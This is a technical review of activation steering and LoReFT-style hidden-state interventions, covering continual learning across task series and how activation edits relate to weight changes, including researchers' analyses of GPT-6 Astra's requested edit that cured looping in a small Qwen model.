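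The gap is much larger on GSM8K than on AxBench, perhaps because a GSM8K solution can run to 512 tokens and must contain the right number, while AxBench answers stop at 128 tokens and aren't penalized for being wrong.

Some of the loss comes from the task itself, since mentioning biochemistry while solving a problem about sandwiches is harder than just solving the problem. Prompting alone lowered Gemma2-9B's MMLU score by 12 points. Scoring also lowered the GSM8K results. For programming concepts, the models sometimes wrote Python code that would have computed the right answer but never stated the number, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong.

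But prompting requires the same thing of the model and lowered its GSM8K score by only about four points, so the awkwardness of the task can't explain most of the damage from either edit.

### Less damage, or just less steering?

The prompt-only edit could also have done better because its effect was weaker. The vectors were trained on instructions of about 17 tokens, while the five-example GSM8K prompts average around 1,000. Four edited tokens may have little influence among so many. To check this, Bao and colleagues had the judge rate the GSM8K answers for the concept, on the same scale from 0 to 2.

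| Concept score on GSM8K answers | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
| Every-token edit | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Prompt-only edit | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

On the Gemma models, the prompt-only edit introduced far less of the concept than editing every token did. Part of its retention, like VeRA's in *PEFT-Arena*, comes from having so little effect. We can't tell from the Gemma results how much retention would remain if both edits steered equally strongly.

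Qwen2.5-32B gives a much better comparison because the two edits brought in the concept equally well. The model solved 78.2% of the problems with the prompt-only edit and 6.6% with the every-token edit, and a weaker effect can't explain that gap. Answers also stayed closer to the question with the prompt-only edit, which had an instruction rating of 1.91 against 1.19, so its overall steering score on these long prompts was higher, at 1.04 against 0.75. However, this is a result for one model, and the edits matched only under the ordinary training objective. With preference training, the every-token edit brought in more of the concept, scoring 1.28 against 1.02.

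A developer could instead edit every token at reduced strength. At half strength, the every-token edit retained more general ability than the prompt-only edit on both benchmarks and both of the larger models. But it may have barely steered the models at that strength. Bao and colleagues measured steering at reduced strength only in a harsh test, where the user told the model to avoid the concept. In that test, the half-strength edit scored 0.12 on Gemma2-9B and 0.15 on Qwen2.5-32B, while the prompt-only edit scored 0.58 and 0.71.

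The every-token edit at 80% strength is more informative because its effect is close to that of the prompt-only edit. On Qwen2.5-32B it scored 0.67 in the harsh test, slightly less than the prompt-only edit, but the model solved only 32.7% of the GSM8K problems, which still left a gap of 45 points.

Bao and colleagues conclude that prompt-only vectors offer a better trade-off between general ability and resistance to such instructions. This conclusion is better supported for Qwen than for Gemma, because they measured resistance on prompts of roughly 50 to 60 tokens but general ability partly on prompts of 1,000 tokens, where the prompt-only edit had lost much of its effect on the Gemma models. Both measurements would have used the same prompts if they had also rated the GSM8K answers produced with the reduced-strength edits for the presence of the concept.

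On both larger models, prompting added more of the concept to the GSM8K answers than either edit did and reduced accuracy less. But prompting did poorly on the harsh test, scoring about 0.1 on all three models.

### How repeated edits can compound

Editing every token might do so much more harm because it directly changes the hidden states of the generated tokens. If only four prompt tokens are edited, say after layer 20, the edit affects the answer mainly through those tokens' cached keys and values in later layers.

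When every token is edited, the layers above the edit compute keys and values from each edited state and cache them for later tokens to use. The hundredth generated token therefore attends to 99 edited generated tokens as well as the edited prompt, and is then edited itself. It also continues from words that the earlier edits influenced. A 20-token prompt with a 128-token answer involves nearly 150 edits, compared with four when only a few prompt tokens are edited.

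In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) call the result "oversteering" and argue that small changes can build up from layer to layer and from token to token. Their method adds vectors once, after prefill, to the stored keys and values of one prompt token. Because no further layers process those stored entries, the method can change them at every layer without one change amplifying the next.

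This is an argument about the mechanism, and their experiments don't measure the build-up. Repeated editing also doesn't always cause a collapse. When Belitsky and colleagues used vectors to encourage step-by-step reasoning, editing at every generated token left GSM8K scores close to the unsteered scores on most of their six models, and their one-time method did better on only three of the six. The harm must also depend on the vector's strength and on the vector itself, since a push towards careful reasoning may suit a maths problem in a way that a push towards biochemistry doesn't.

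Bao and colleagues looked for the damage in the attention patterns of Gemma2-2B, using one concept and the question "How can I make a cake?". In the layer just above the every-token edit, three of the eight attention heads almost stopped attending to the words of the question and attended mostly to the start-of-text marker instead. With the prompt-only edit, the pattern stayed close to that of the unsteered model. If the same happens during a maths problem, the model loses information about the numbers it needs. But this is only one example, and the researchers didn't connect the attention changes to wrong answers.

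An edit can do harm even when it applies only to the prompt. In a smaller experiment with ten concepts, Bao and colleagues also trained vectors that edited every prompt token but no generated tokens. The table shows the best score on Gemma2-9B for each choice of positions across a range of training settings. They selected the best overall and concept scores separately.

| Edited tokens | Best overall score | Best concept score |
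|---|---|---|
| First two and last two of the prompt | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| Every token in prompt and answer | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Editing the whole prompt brought the most of the concept into the answers but made them the worst overall. So the number of edited prompt tokens matters even when generated tokens aren't edited. The benchmark comparison changes both the number of edited prompt tokens and whether generated tokens are edited, and we therefore can't tell how much of the 60-point gap on GSM8K comes from repeated editing during the answer. Running GSM8K with the whole-prompt vectors would help separate the two effects.

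The prompt-only edit seems to change each token it edits at least as much as the every-token edit does. Its learned directions had lengths of about 10 to 40, while those of the every-token edit were mostly shorter than 10. On Gemma2-9B, both versions started with the same strength α, and the learning rate was too low to change α much, so each of the four prompt-only edits was probably larger than a single every-token edit. Any protection of the model's general abilities therefore comes from making fewer edits in less harmful places.

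### From steering vectors to LoReFT

Like the prompt-only vectors, LoReFT doesn't edit generated tokens, which seems to have helped most on Qwen2.5-32B. Its edits therefore can't build up from one generated token to the next. They can still build up from layer to layer during prefill, because LoReFT usually acts at several layers, whereas the prompt-only vectors act at just one. LoReFT also often edits more than four tokens.

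The two kinds of edit can be identical at the start of a prompt. A token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the first two tokens of a Gemma prompt, which are always the same formatting tokens, have the same hidden states whatever the user writes. At each of these positions, LoReFT would therefore add the same vector for every prompt.

The hidden states at the end of the prompt do depend on the user's text, so LoReFT can do things there that a fixed vector can't, including overfit. Bao and colleagues report that even a rank-1 ReFT edit on Gemma2-2B could learn to steer on its 72 training instructions and fail on new ones. They suspect that this is why rank-4 LoReFT scored 0.777 on Gemma2-9B, while their prompt-only vector scored 0.859. An edit that works only on familiar prompts might also leave MMLU and GSM8K scores unchanged. It would then seem to preserve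 general abilities only because it doesn't work on new prompts, so a test of LoReFT needs to measure the target gain on new prompts too.

The losses are unlikely to be as large with LoReFT. Bao and colleagues didn't run it on the general benchmarks, but a vector that forces an unrelated topic into every answer is a severe case. Someone using LoReFT to train a model to answer science questions wants changes that conflict much less with other tasks. Still, LoReFT lowered the arithmetic scores of all five models that Liang and colleagues trained on maths problems, so editing only the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its existing abilities.

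## Training one intervention on a series of tasks

A model in use may have to learn one task after another. Training a single LoReFT intervention this way can lower scores on earlier tasks, even though LoReFT never changes the model's weights. Hossen and colleagues trained one intervention, here a set of edits at every layer, on eight tasks in turn. By the end of the series, scores on Llama-3.2-1B had fallen by an average of 33.1 points from their level right after each task's own training. On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average drop was 26.9 points.

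The forgetting happened inside the intervention, because each new task changed the same R, W and b that the earlier tasks depended on.

### Eight tasks and two scores

The tasks come from *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark designed to be hard for chat models and unlike the data they had already seen. Each task has 5,000 training examples, and the tasks follow a fixed order.

| Order | Task | What the model must produce |
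|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-STANCE | The stance of a Chinese social media post towards a given target |
| 2 | FOMC | Whether a central bank statement is hawkish or dovish |
| 3 | MeetingBank | A summary of a city council meeting |
| 4 | Py150 | The next line of a Python program |
| 5 | ScienceQA | The answer to a school science question |
| 6, 7 | NumGLUE-cm, NumGLUE-ds | The answer to an arithmetic problem, as a bare number |
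| 8 | 20Minuten | A simplified version of a German news article |

Hossen and colleagues report two scores. Final performance is the average score on all eight tasks after training on the last one. Loss on earlier tasks is the average drop in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the series. A task whose score has risen by then counts as a drop of zero.

Suppose that in a series of three tasks, the first score falls from 60 to 40, the second rises from 50 to 55, and the third stays at 70. Final performance is 55 and the loss is 20 / 3, or 6.7 points. Their sum is 61.7, slightly above 60, the average score right after training on each task. The sum equals that average if no task improves later and is higher otherwise, so it roughly indicates how well a method first learned the tasks.

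### Did LoReFT forget more than LoRA?

In Hossen and colleagues' main comparison, a LoRA adapter trained on the same series loses 17.0 points on Llama-3.2-1B, about half of LoReFT's 33.1. *TreeLoRA* (2025), which introduced a competing method for learning tasks in series, reports an identical LoRA result, down to the variation between runs. The LoRA and LoReFT numbers therefore don't come from one controlled experiment.

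The setups differ. The LoRA score averages three runs, and the LoReFT score comes from one. For this model, Hossen and colleagues list inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 0.0002. *TreeLoRA* lists prompts of up to 1,024 tokens and gives its LoRA baselines a learning rate of 0.0001 in one place and 0.001 in another. The number of passes over the data also differs slightly on two tasks.

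Differences like these can change the results substantially. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, *TreeLoRA* reports a loss of 18.5 points for sequential LoRA, while Wang and colleagues report 45.7 for the same method, model and tasks. A small part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues average over the seven tasks that can be forgotten; dividing by eight would make their figure 40.1. The rest must come from how the two groups trained and tested.

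So the control experiment shows that freezing the weights doesn't prevent forgetting across a series. It doesn't show that LoReFT is worse than LoRA.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same series

Wang and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and measured both kinds of forgetting. The table shows the loss on earlier tasks in the series and the score on the GSM8K maths problems, which weren't part of the series.

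| Model | Loss on earlier tasks: full | Loss on earlier tasks: LoRA | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after full | GSM8K: after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.3 | 45.7 | 26.1 | 3.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 7.0 | 36.5 | 43.1 | 2.1 | 24.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 8.4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 3.9 | 18.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.9 | 28.4 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 22.1 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 15.4 | 9.0 | 33.2 | 4.3 | 22.7 |

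On four of the five models, LoRA forgot far more of the series than full fine-tuning did. On all five, it kept far more of the model's original skill at maths. (LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the methods may not be the whole cause.)

Some of the forgetting measured here is a temporary failure to answer in the required format. With LoRA, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 45.2 on the central bank task after the Python training. Its score fell to 0 after the next task, school science, then rose to 42.1 after the arithmetic task that followed, without further training on central bank statements. With full fine-tuning, the score likewise fell from 65.8 to 0 and then rose to 59.5.

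A lost skill wouldn't return like this. *SAE-FD* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, describes this task as scored by exact match with the reference answer. The model had probably started to answer in the style of the science questions, and every such answer counted as wrong.

The final task had the same effect on a larger scale. After training on German news, the LoRA model scored 0 on school science and on both arithmetic tasks. Its loss was 24.5 points just before the German training, calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues list after each task, and 45.7 points afterward. Hossen and colleagues also blame conflicting output formats for the failure of their single intervention, so part of its 33.1-point loss may have the same cause.

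In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on BERT, but it also learned less. Adding the points lost to forgetting back to the final scores gives an average right after training of roughly 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Guessing would score about 50%, since all four tasks have two possible answers. Both methods used the same low learning rate, which may have kept LoRA from learning much that it could forget. Training only the final classifier, with every layer of BERT frozen, also kept forgetting low, at 3.1 points.

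### How CRAFT shares interventions

Hossen and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, uses a separate intervention for each group of similar tasks instead of one for all tasks. The edits have rank 8 and apply at every layer to the first 15 and last 15 tokens of the prompt, with separate functions for the two ends.

When a new task arrives, CRAFT first trains a temporary intervention on it for 100 steps. It then runs stored prompts from the earlier tasks through the original model, the model with the temporary intervention, and the model with each existing shared one. It compares the predictions using a symmetric form of the KL divergence. In simplified form, the distance between the new task and a shared intervention is

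distance = D(new, shared) / min(D(original, new), D(original, shared))

If the temporary intervention has moved predictions by 0.5 from the original model, the shared one has moved them by 0.8, and the two differ by 0.2, the distance is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The task joins the closest shared intervention if the distance is at most 0.7, and otherwise starts a new one. Without the division, two interventions that have barely changed the model would look alike.

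On Llama-3.2-1B, the method sorted the eight tasks into three groups. The stance, central bank and arithmetic tasks, which all have short answers, formed one group. Meeting summaries had their own intervention. The third group combined Python, school science and German news, so the method doesn't sort tasks by subject.

A task that joins a group starts training from the group's current intervention. CRAFT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

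loss = task loss + 0.3 × KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

Here p_before is the prediction with the shared intervention from before the task arrived, and p_now is the current prediction. The penalty pulls the model towards what the group has already learned, which a pull towards the original model would erase.

After training, CRAFT doesn't simply replace the old shared intervention. It takes a weighted average of the old and new parameters, where the new ones get the weight

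w = 0.6 / (0.6 + KL)

and KL is the divergence left at the end of training. In a longer series, the first arithmetic task ended with a divergence of 1.83, so CRAFT kept only a quarter of the change.

When LoReFT interventions are averaged, the rows of the resulting R are usually not orthonormal, even if the rows of each original R were. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 instead of 1. In some of the merged interventions, the rows were far from orthonormal. These interventions still change hidden states only along the rows of R, but they no longer set the values along those rows to exactly Wh + b.

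Finally, each task has its own edits to the last prompt tokens in the deepest 38% of layers, and training on later tasks cannot change them. To apply the right edits, CRAFT has to identify which task a prompt belongs to. It does this with linear classifiers on the hidden states, which it refits from stored prompts whenever a task is added.

### What CRAFT gained

The table compares CRAFT with sequential LoRA and TreeLoRA, the LoRA method that forgot least. TreeLoRA restrains updates using the similarity between tasks' gradients. The first column of scores is for the untrained model, prompted with six solved examples.

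| Model | Untrained: final | LoRA: final | LoRA: loss | TreeLoRA: final | TreeLoRA: loss | CRAFT: final | CRAFT: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.2 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 36.1 | 7.4 | 39.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 32.3 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 35.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.9 | 34.3 | 18.5 | 43.5 | 3.5 | 43.7 | 2.3 |

CRAFT had the least forgetting on all three models. Its final performance was 3.3 points higher than TreeLoRA's on the smallest model and 0.2 points higher on the largest, though the 0.2-point difference is within the variation between runs.

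CRAFT also seems to learn each task less well. On Gemma-2B, its final performance and loss add up to 37.7, compared with 47.2 for sequential LoRA. Hossen and colleagues themselves suggest that learning limits CRAFT more than retention does on this model. Some of its low forgetting therefore comes from having learned less.

On other series, better retention alone can't explain CRAFT's lead. In one order of four text classification tasks, CRAFT finished at 74.6 and the best baseline, TreeLoRA, at 53.8. TreeLoRA lost only 5.7 points to forgetting, so it would have been about 15 points behind even if it had forgotten nothing. Either CRAFT learned these tasks much better, or the setups differed, which is possible because the baseline scores again come from the *TreeLoRA* paper.

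Low averages can also hide a large loss on one task. Hossen and colleagues added seven classification tasks to the eight, making a series of 15, and CRAFT's average loss was 4.3 points. The Python task, however, fell from 42.9 to 19.3. It dropped six times, each time because another task had joined its group:

42.9 → 40.3 → 34.4 → 31.7 → 25.6 → 21.1 → 19.3

Between these events its score didn't change, because training one shared intervention doesn't alter the others. Sharing could also raise scores. The Chinese stance task, for example, rose from 51 to 56 when the central bank task joined its group, which couldn't happen with fully separate interventions.

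### How much the penalty contributes

The penalty alone only partly solves the problem. When Hossen and colleagues added it to the single intervention trained on all eight tasks, the loss on Llama-3.2-1B fell from 33.1 to 12.8 points, but final performance was 25.1, six points below the untrained model with examples in its prompt.

They also removed it from the full method. This test used validation data and allowed at most two tasks per intervention, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

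| Version | Final performance | Loss, all tasks | Loss, tasks that a later task joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 46.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Penalty, but the new state replaces the old | 43.2 | 3.4 | 13.7 |
| No penalty | 41.6 | 5.4 | 21.6 |

When tasks share an intervention, forgetting is severe without the penalty and mild with both the penalty and the weighted merge. But the eight tasks formed six groups (two pairs and four single tasks), so only the earlier task in each pair could be forgotten. The last column averages over those two tasks.

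Hossen and colleagues also give a limit on how much a merge can change the model's performance on an old task. If the task is scored from 0 to 1, its expected score can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the model's complete answers to that task's prompts before and after the merge. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. They acknowledge that the training penalty doesn't enforce this limit, because the penalty measures divergence on the new task's prompts.

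### Editing hidden states or keeping tasks apart?

CRAFT differs from the LoRA baselines in two ways. It edits hidden states, and at test time it identifies the task and loads the matching intervention. TreeLoRA also stores an adapter for each task, but at test time it uses the most recent one for every task.

Most of the evidence suggests that forgetting was low because different groups of tasks had separate interventions. The single intervention, which used the same kind of edit, led to a great deal of forgetting. With the usual distance threshold, Hossen and colleagues' eight tasks formed six groups, the loss was 0.40 points, and final performance was 45.9. When they tightened the threshold so that the tasks formed seven groups, the loss fell to 0.06 points and final performance to 45.4. On a series of three maths and science tasks, every task got its own intervention, so the loss was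 necessarily zero.

Training separately on each task also helps when fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on eight tasks in turn and a separate copy on each task, using 500 examples per task. The single copy's average score after the last task was 23.0, while the separate copies averaged 57.6.

The obvious comparison for CRAFT is a system with one LoRA adapter per task, chosen by a similar task identifier. Such a system would lose nothing on earlier tasks as long as it recognised them, and tasks are easy to recognise on this benchmark, where CRAFT identified the right one for 510 of 512 single prompts. Hossen and colleagues count the parameters that separate adapters would need but don't report their performance. They also don't apply CRAFT's routing, penalty and merging to LoRA adapters, which would isolate the effect of editing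 hidden states.

Their comparison also omits plain full fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to a final score of 48.7, above CRAFT's 43.7, despite losing 8.3 points along the way. Mixing in some data from earlier tasks raised the final score to 55.5 and slightly improved results on those tasks. These numbers don't establish a ranking, because sequential LoRA's results vary so much between studies, but they do make CRAFT's lead over LoRA methods weak evidence of how it would compare with full fine-tuning.

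### What has to be stored

For the series of 15 tasks on Llama-3.2-1B, the stored parameters come to:

- 15.73 million for a separate LoReFT intervention per task;
- 12.78 million for a separate LoRA adapter per task, on two attention matrices in each layer;
- 6.36 million for CRAFT, which formed four shared interventions and kept 15 small private parts.

CRAFT stores half as many parameters as separate LoRA adapters because similar tasks share interventions. Without sharing, LoReFT needs more parameters than LoRA in this configuration, about 1.05 million per task compared with 0.85 million. Sharing LoRA adapters between similar tasks would also save space. All of CRAFT's forgetting happens inside shared interventions, so sharing more to save space increases the risk of forgetting.

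The reduction in parameters is also small in absolute terms, because 15 LoRA adapters take up only about 1% of the model's size. CRAFT's parameter count leaves out the data it needs to recognise tasks, including 64 stored prompts per task and their hidden-state features. Hossen and colleagues give a figure of 4.2 megabytes for each pairing of a task with a shared intervention, so the features for this series would take about 250 megabytes, roughly ten times as much as the interventions themselves at 32-bit precision. A developer could delete the features after fitting the classifiers, but would have to recompute them before adding another task.

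### CoRe and image classifiers

Luo and colleagues applied LoReFT's formula to image models before CRAFT used it for series of language tasks. Their method, CoRe, edits the hidden states of a vision transformer, a model that processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens. In their hardest test, new image classes arrive in batches, and the model must tell apart all the classes seen so far without knowing which batch an image belongs to.

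CoRe had the highest final accuracy on six of the seven datasets in this test, beating the best alternative by 0.1 to 2.0 points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, CoRe reached 86.0%. Adapters, which are small trained modules inserted into the network, reached 85.2%, while full fine-tuning and the unmodified model both reached 81.3%. On the seventh dataset, ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, CoRe scored 49.1%, below the unmodified model's 49.4%.

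CoRe trains its intervention on the first batch only, then freezes everything except the final classifier, which it extends by averaging the features of each new class. Later classes can't overwrite the intervention because they never train it. These gains are therefore little evidence of whether an intervention can survive training on a series of tasks. The experiments test how well features adapted to the first batch work for later ones, and the results suggest that features edited by LoReFT work well.

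The comparison includes visual prompts and a method that rescales and shifts features, but it has no LoRA baseline, so it can't show that editing hidden states is better than a low-rank change to the weights, even for images.

### The original abilities remain untested

CRAFT's score for lost performance covers only tasks learned earlier in the series. Luo and colleagues report accuracy over the classes or tasks seen so far, which would reflect such a loss but doesn't isolate it. Neither study tests the abilities the model had before the series began.

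CRAFT had the means to test general abilities, because Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark to include tests of general ability, instruction following and safety before and after the series of tasks. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) ran the general ability tests on models trained with several LoRA methods on the same eight tasks, and found that general abilities often declined.

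CRAFT's classifiers assign every prompt to one of the tasks in the series, even if it fits none of them. If a user asked for a poem or a travel plan, CRAFT would still load an intervention trained for something else, such as Python or central bank statements. A developer could add a class for unrelated prompts and switch the interventions off for them.

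## When a weight change is an activation edit

Some edits to hidden states are equivalent to weight changes. If a LoReFT edit acts at every token on the output of a single weight matrix, a developer can build the edit into that matrix, and the resulting model computes exactly the same outputs as the model with the separate edit. Comparisons such as the one between CRAFT and TreeLoRA assume that editing hidden states and changing weights are different operations.

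### Folding an edit into a matrix

Take a matrix V that writes to the residual stream, such as the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward part. For an input x it produces Vx. Applying LoReFT's formula to that output gives

Φ(Vx) = Vx + Rᵀ(WVx + b − RVx) = [V + Rᵀ(W − R)V]x + Rᵀb

The expression in square brackets is a new weight matrix. It differs from V by Rᵀ(W − R)V, which has rank at most r because R has r rows. The remaining term, Rᵀb, is a constant vector that the layer can add as a bias. In LoRA's notation, B is Rᵀ and A is (W − R)V.

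For example, let V have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 0.5. For x = (1, 1), V produces (3, 4), and the edit replaces the first number with the second plus 0.5, giving (4.5, 4). Folding the edit into V gives a matrix whose rows are both (3, 1) and a bias of (0.5, 0), which also produce (4.5, 4) for the same x.

The two versions produce the same output for every input, so storing the edit as an intervention or as a weight change makes no difference to benchmark scores, including scores on tests of old abilities. Training the two forms could still lead to different edits, since gradient descent adjusts W in one case and A in the other.

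Folding works for any edit that is a linear function of the output plus a constant. *WAQS* (2026) uses this in a steering method that adjusts each hidden state differently without adding computation when the model runs.

Not every LoRA update is a LoReFT edit, though, because LoReFT computes its edit from V's output, while LoRA computes its update from V's input, x. If V is square and invertible, every rank-r LoRA update to V is also a rank-r LoReFT edit of its output. But the last feed-forward matrix isn't square. In Qwen3.5-0.8B it maps 3,584 numbers to 1,024, so it sends at least 2,560 independent directions in x to zero. A LoRA update can depend on x's components along those directions, which a LoReFT edit can't recover from the output.

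### What folding can't reproduce

A modified V must give the same output for any two tokens that give it the same input. LoReFT can edit one token's representation and leave the other's unchanged, because it acts only at chosen prompt tokens. A developer could also apply an unmerged LoRA adapter only at chosen positions, but it would then effectively be an intervention on activations.

LoReFT also edits the residual stream instead of one component's output. *ReFT* names LoRA on the attention output matrix as the nearest equivalent, but the two aren't identical. Write M for Rᵀ(W − R). Editing the hidden state after layer l adds

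Mh(l) + Rᵀb = Mh(l−1) + Ma(l) + Mf(l) + Rᵀb

Only Mf(l) and the constant fold neatly into the layer's last matrix. The other two terms depend on the embedding, the earlier layers and this layer's attention. Changing the matrices that produce those contributions would also change the inputs to the layers in between, whereas LoReFT edits the residual stream after those layers have run.

The part that doesn't fold into the weights can be large. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that the feed-forward output accounted for only 40–70% of the size of a layer's total output in a Llama 3.2 model.

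They also show that weight changes and activation edits can produce different functions. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream, F(x) is what the layer adds, and both lie along the same direction. Changing the layer's last matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while a linear edit to the sum rescales both by the same factor. If the new task needs 2x + 3F(x), neither is enough alone, but multiplying F(x) by 1.5 in the weights and then doubling the sum gives the right result.

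In the reported experiments, linear edits to the residual stream came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, using 0.04% of the parameters. Training weights and edits together improved on either alone by up to 3.8%. These scores are for the trained tasks. Mathematically, an edit to the stream changes old and new contributions together, but this doesn't mean it preserves other abilities better. It may even harm them more, because it also rewrites what earlier layers have stored in the stream.

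### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model

In November 2026, a widely read experiment started an argument about whether one kind of model change counts as weight editing or activation steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient training. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

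As Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Astra wrote Python programs to do this and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text, rather than just looking at the numbers.

The small model's main problem was looping. It repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it ran out of space, and 93% of its MATH-500 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the repair from Astra's published logs:

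1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran them through the model and averaged the hidden states at one layer for each version. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gave a "loop direction" u.
3. In layers 15 and 19, it changed the last feed-forward matrix V so that its output pushed against u.

For each column v_j of V that it edited, Astra used the rule

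v_j → v_j − α(u · v_j)u

With α = 1, the column no longer adds anything along u. With α = 6, a column that used to add 1 along u adds −5. Astra tried several versions, each on a fresh batch of practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
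| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The versions that change every column are folded LoReFT edits of rank 1. Setting R = uᵀ, W = (1 − α)uᵀ and b = 0 in the formula above turns V into V − αuuᵀV, which is Astra's rule. The final version is not a LoReFT edit, because it treats 64 columns differently from the rest, and LoReFT acts on the output, after the columns' contributions have been summed. It is a rank-1 LoRA update with B = u and A = gᵀ, where g has one entry per column and is zero for the unedited ones. This update adds (g · x)u to the output at each token.

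Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, conclude that Astra was steering activations rather than editing weights "natively". The edit pushed activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Researchers already used such methods, and *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) builds on one that keeps a direction fixed and learns how strongly to apply it to each hidden state. Wang and colleagues are right about what the edit does, but "weight edit" is an equally accurate description algebraically. Their objection is stronger when applied to how Astra found the edit, since the method of contrasting texts comes from the steering literature.

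Viewing the edit as steering also suggested how to improve it. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained the vector that sets its strength, and report that this made the edit more effective. Barry reached a similar result without gradient training. He recorded activations from looping and productive passages, then used linear programming to find strengths that push looping tokens away from u and barely move productive ones. His edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same tests.

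The two analyses differ on how much the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the small model's own output did. In Barry's tests, a direction taken from the model's own output scored 47.8%, only about four points lower than one taken from the invented texts.

Astra's edit also raised the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 21.0% to 62.3%. This is weak evidence of retention, because the unedited model looped there too and its score was already low. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) tests retention better by running the model with its thinking mode off. With the edit, MATH-500 fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, which could be chance, while GSM8K rose from 55.5% to 57.3% and the programming test HumanEval from 34.1% to 36.6%. The edit therefore did no clear damage on these tests, even though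 it acts at every token, including the generated ones.

That contrasts with the every-token steering vectors of Bao and colleagues, which almost eliminated GSM8K performance. One likely reason is that Astra's push varies with the input. Syed found it was 40–56% larger on looping text than on finished answers. It also moves the model towards finishing its work rather than towards an unrelated topic. LoReFT couldn't respond to a loop because it makes all its edits before the answer begins.

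### A weight edit that acts as a steering vector

Syed also fixed the loops with gradient training, which produced a simpler edit than Astra's. Syed trained the small model on its own correct answers and updated only the weights with the largest gradients. Training 1,398 weights this way raised accuracy on MATH-500 from about 15% to 43% at a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16%. A rank-16 LoRA, which changed 409 million weights once merged, reached 41%.

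Nearly two thirds of the 1,398 weights were in four matrix columns in the first three layers. Each of these columns multiplies an activation that hardly varies from token to token. If that activation is always close to μ, changing the column by a vector Δ adds about μΔ to the residual stream at every token, as a steering vector would. Qwen3.5's linear layers have no bias terms, so training produced the effect of one by changing these columns.

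To check this, Syed trained only those four columns, then replaced the weight change with three fixed vectors added to the original model. On 96 problems, the vectors scored 45.8%, the weight change 42.7%, and the original model 11.5%. The model finished its reasoning on 57 of the problems with the vectors and 69 with the weight change, so the match wasn't perfect. Syed didn't test whether the remaining weights in the full 1,398-weight edit also act as a constant.

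The size of the edit mattered a great deal when Syed combined a larger version (139,750 trained weights) with Astra's. The table shows results at the longer limit of 32,768 tokens and counts only answers that were finished and correct.

| Edit | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% |
| Syed's | 45.6% | 16.2% |
| Syed's at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% |
| Both at full strength | 49.7% | 0.5% |
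| Astra's, with Syed's at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% |
| Astra's, with Syed's at quarter strength | 59.8% | 20.9% |

At full strength, the added edit made the model stop too early, and the median answer shrank to 1,068 tokens. Halving the edit's strength raised the score by 12.5 points, with no change to the edit's direction, its rank or the weights involved.

### When a fixed vector is enough

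Training fixed steering vectors tests how much an edit gains from depending on its input. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trained vector at the end of each layer, at every token, and froze everything else. For Llama-3.1 8B, this is 131,072 trained parameters. They trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for putting the correct answer in a box, and compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K.

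| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | Fixed vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
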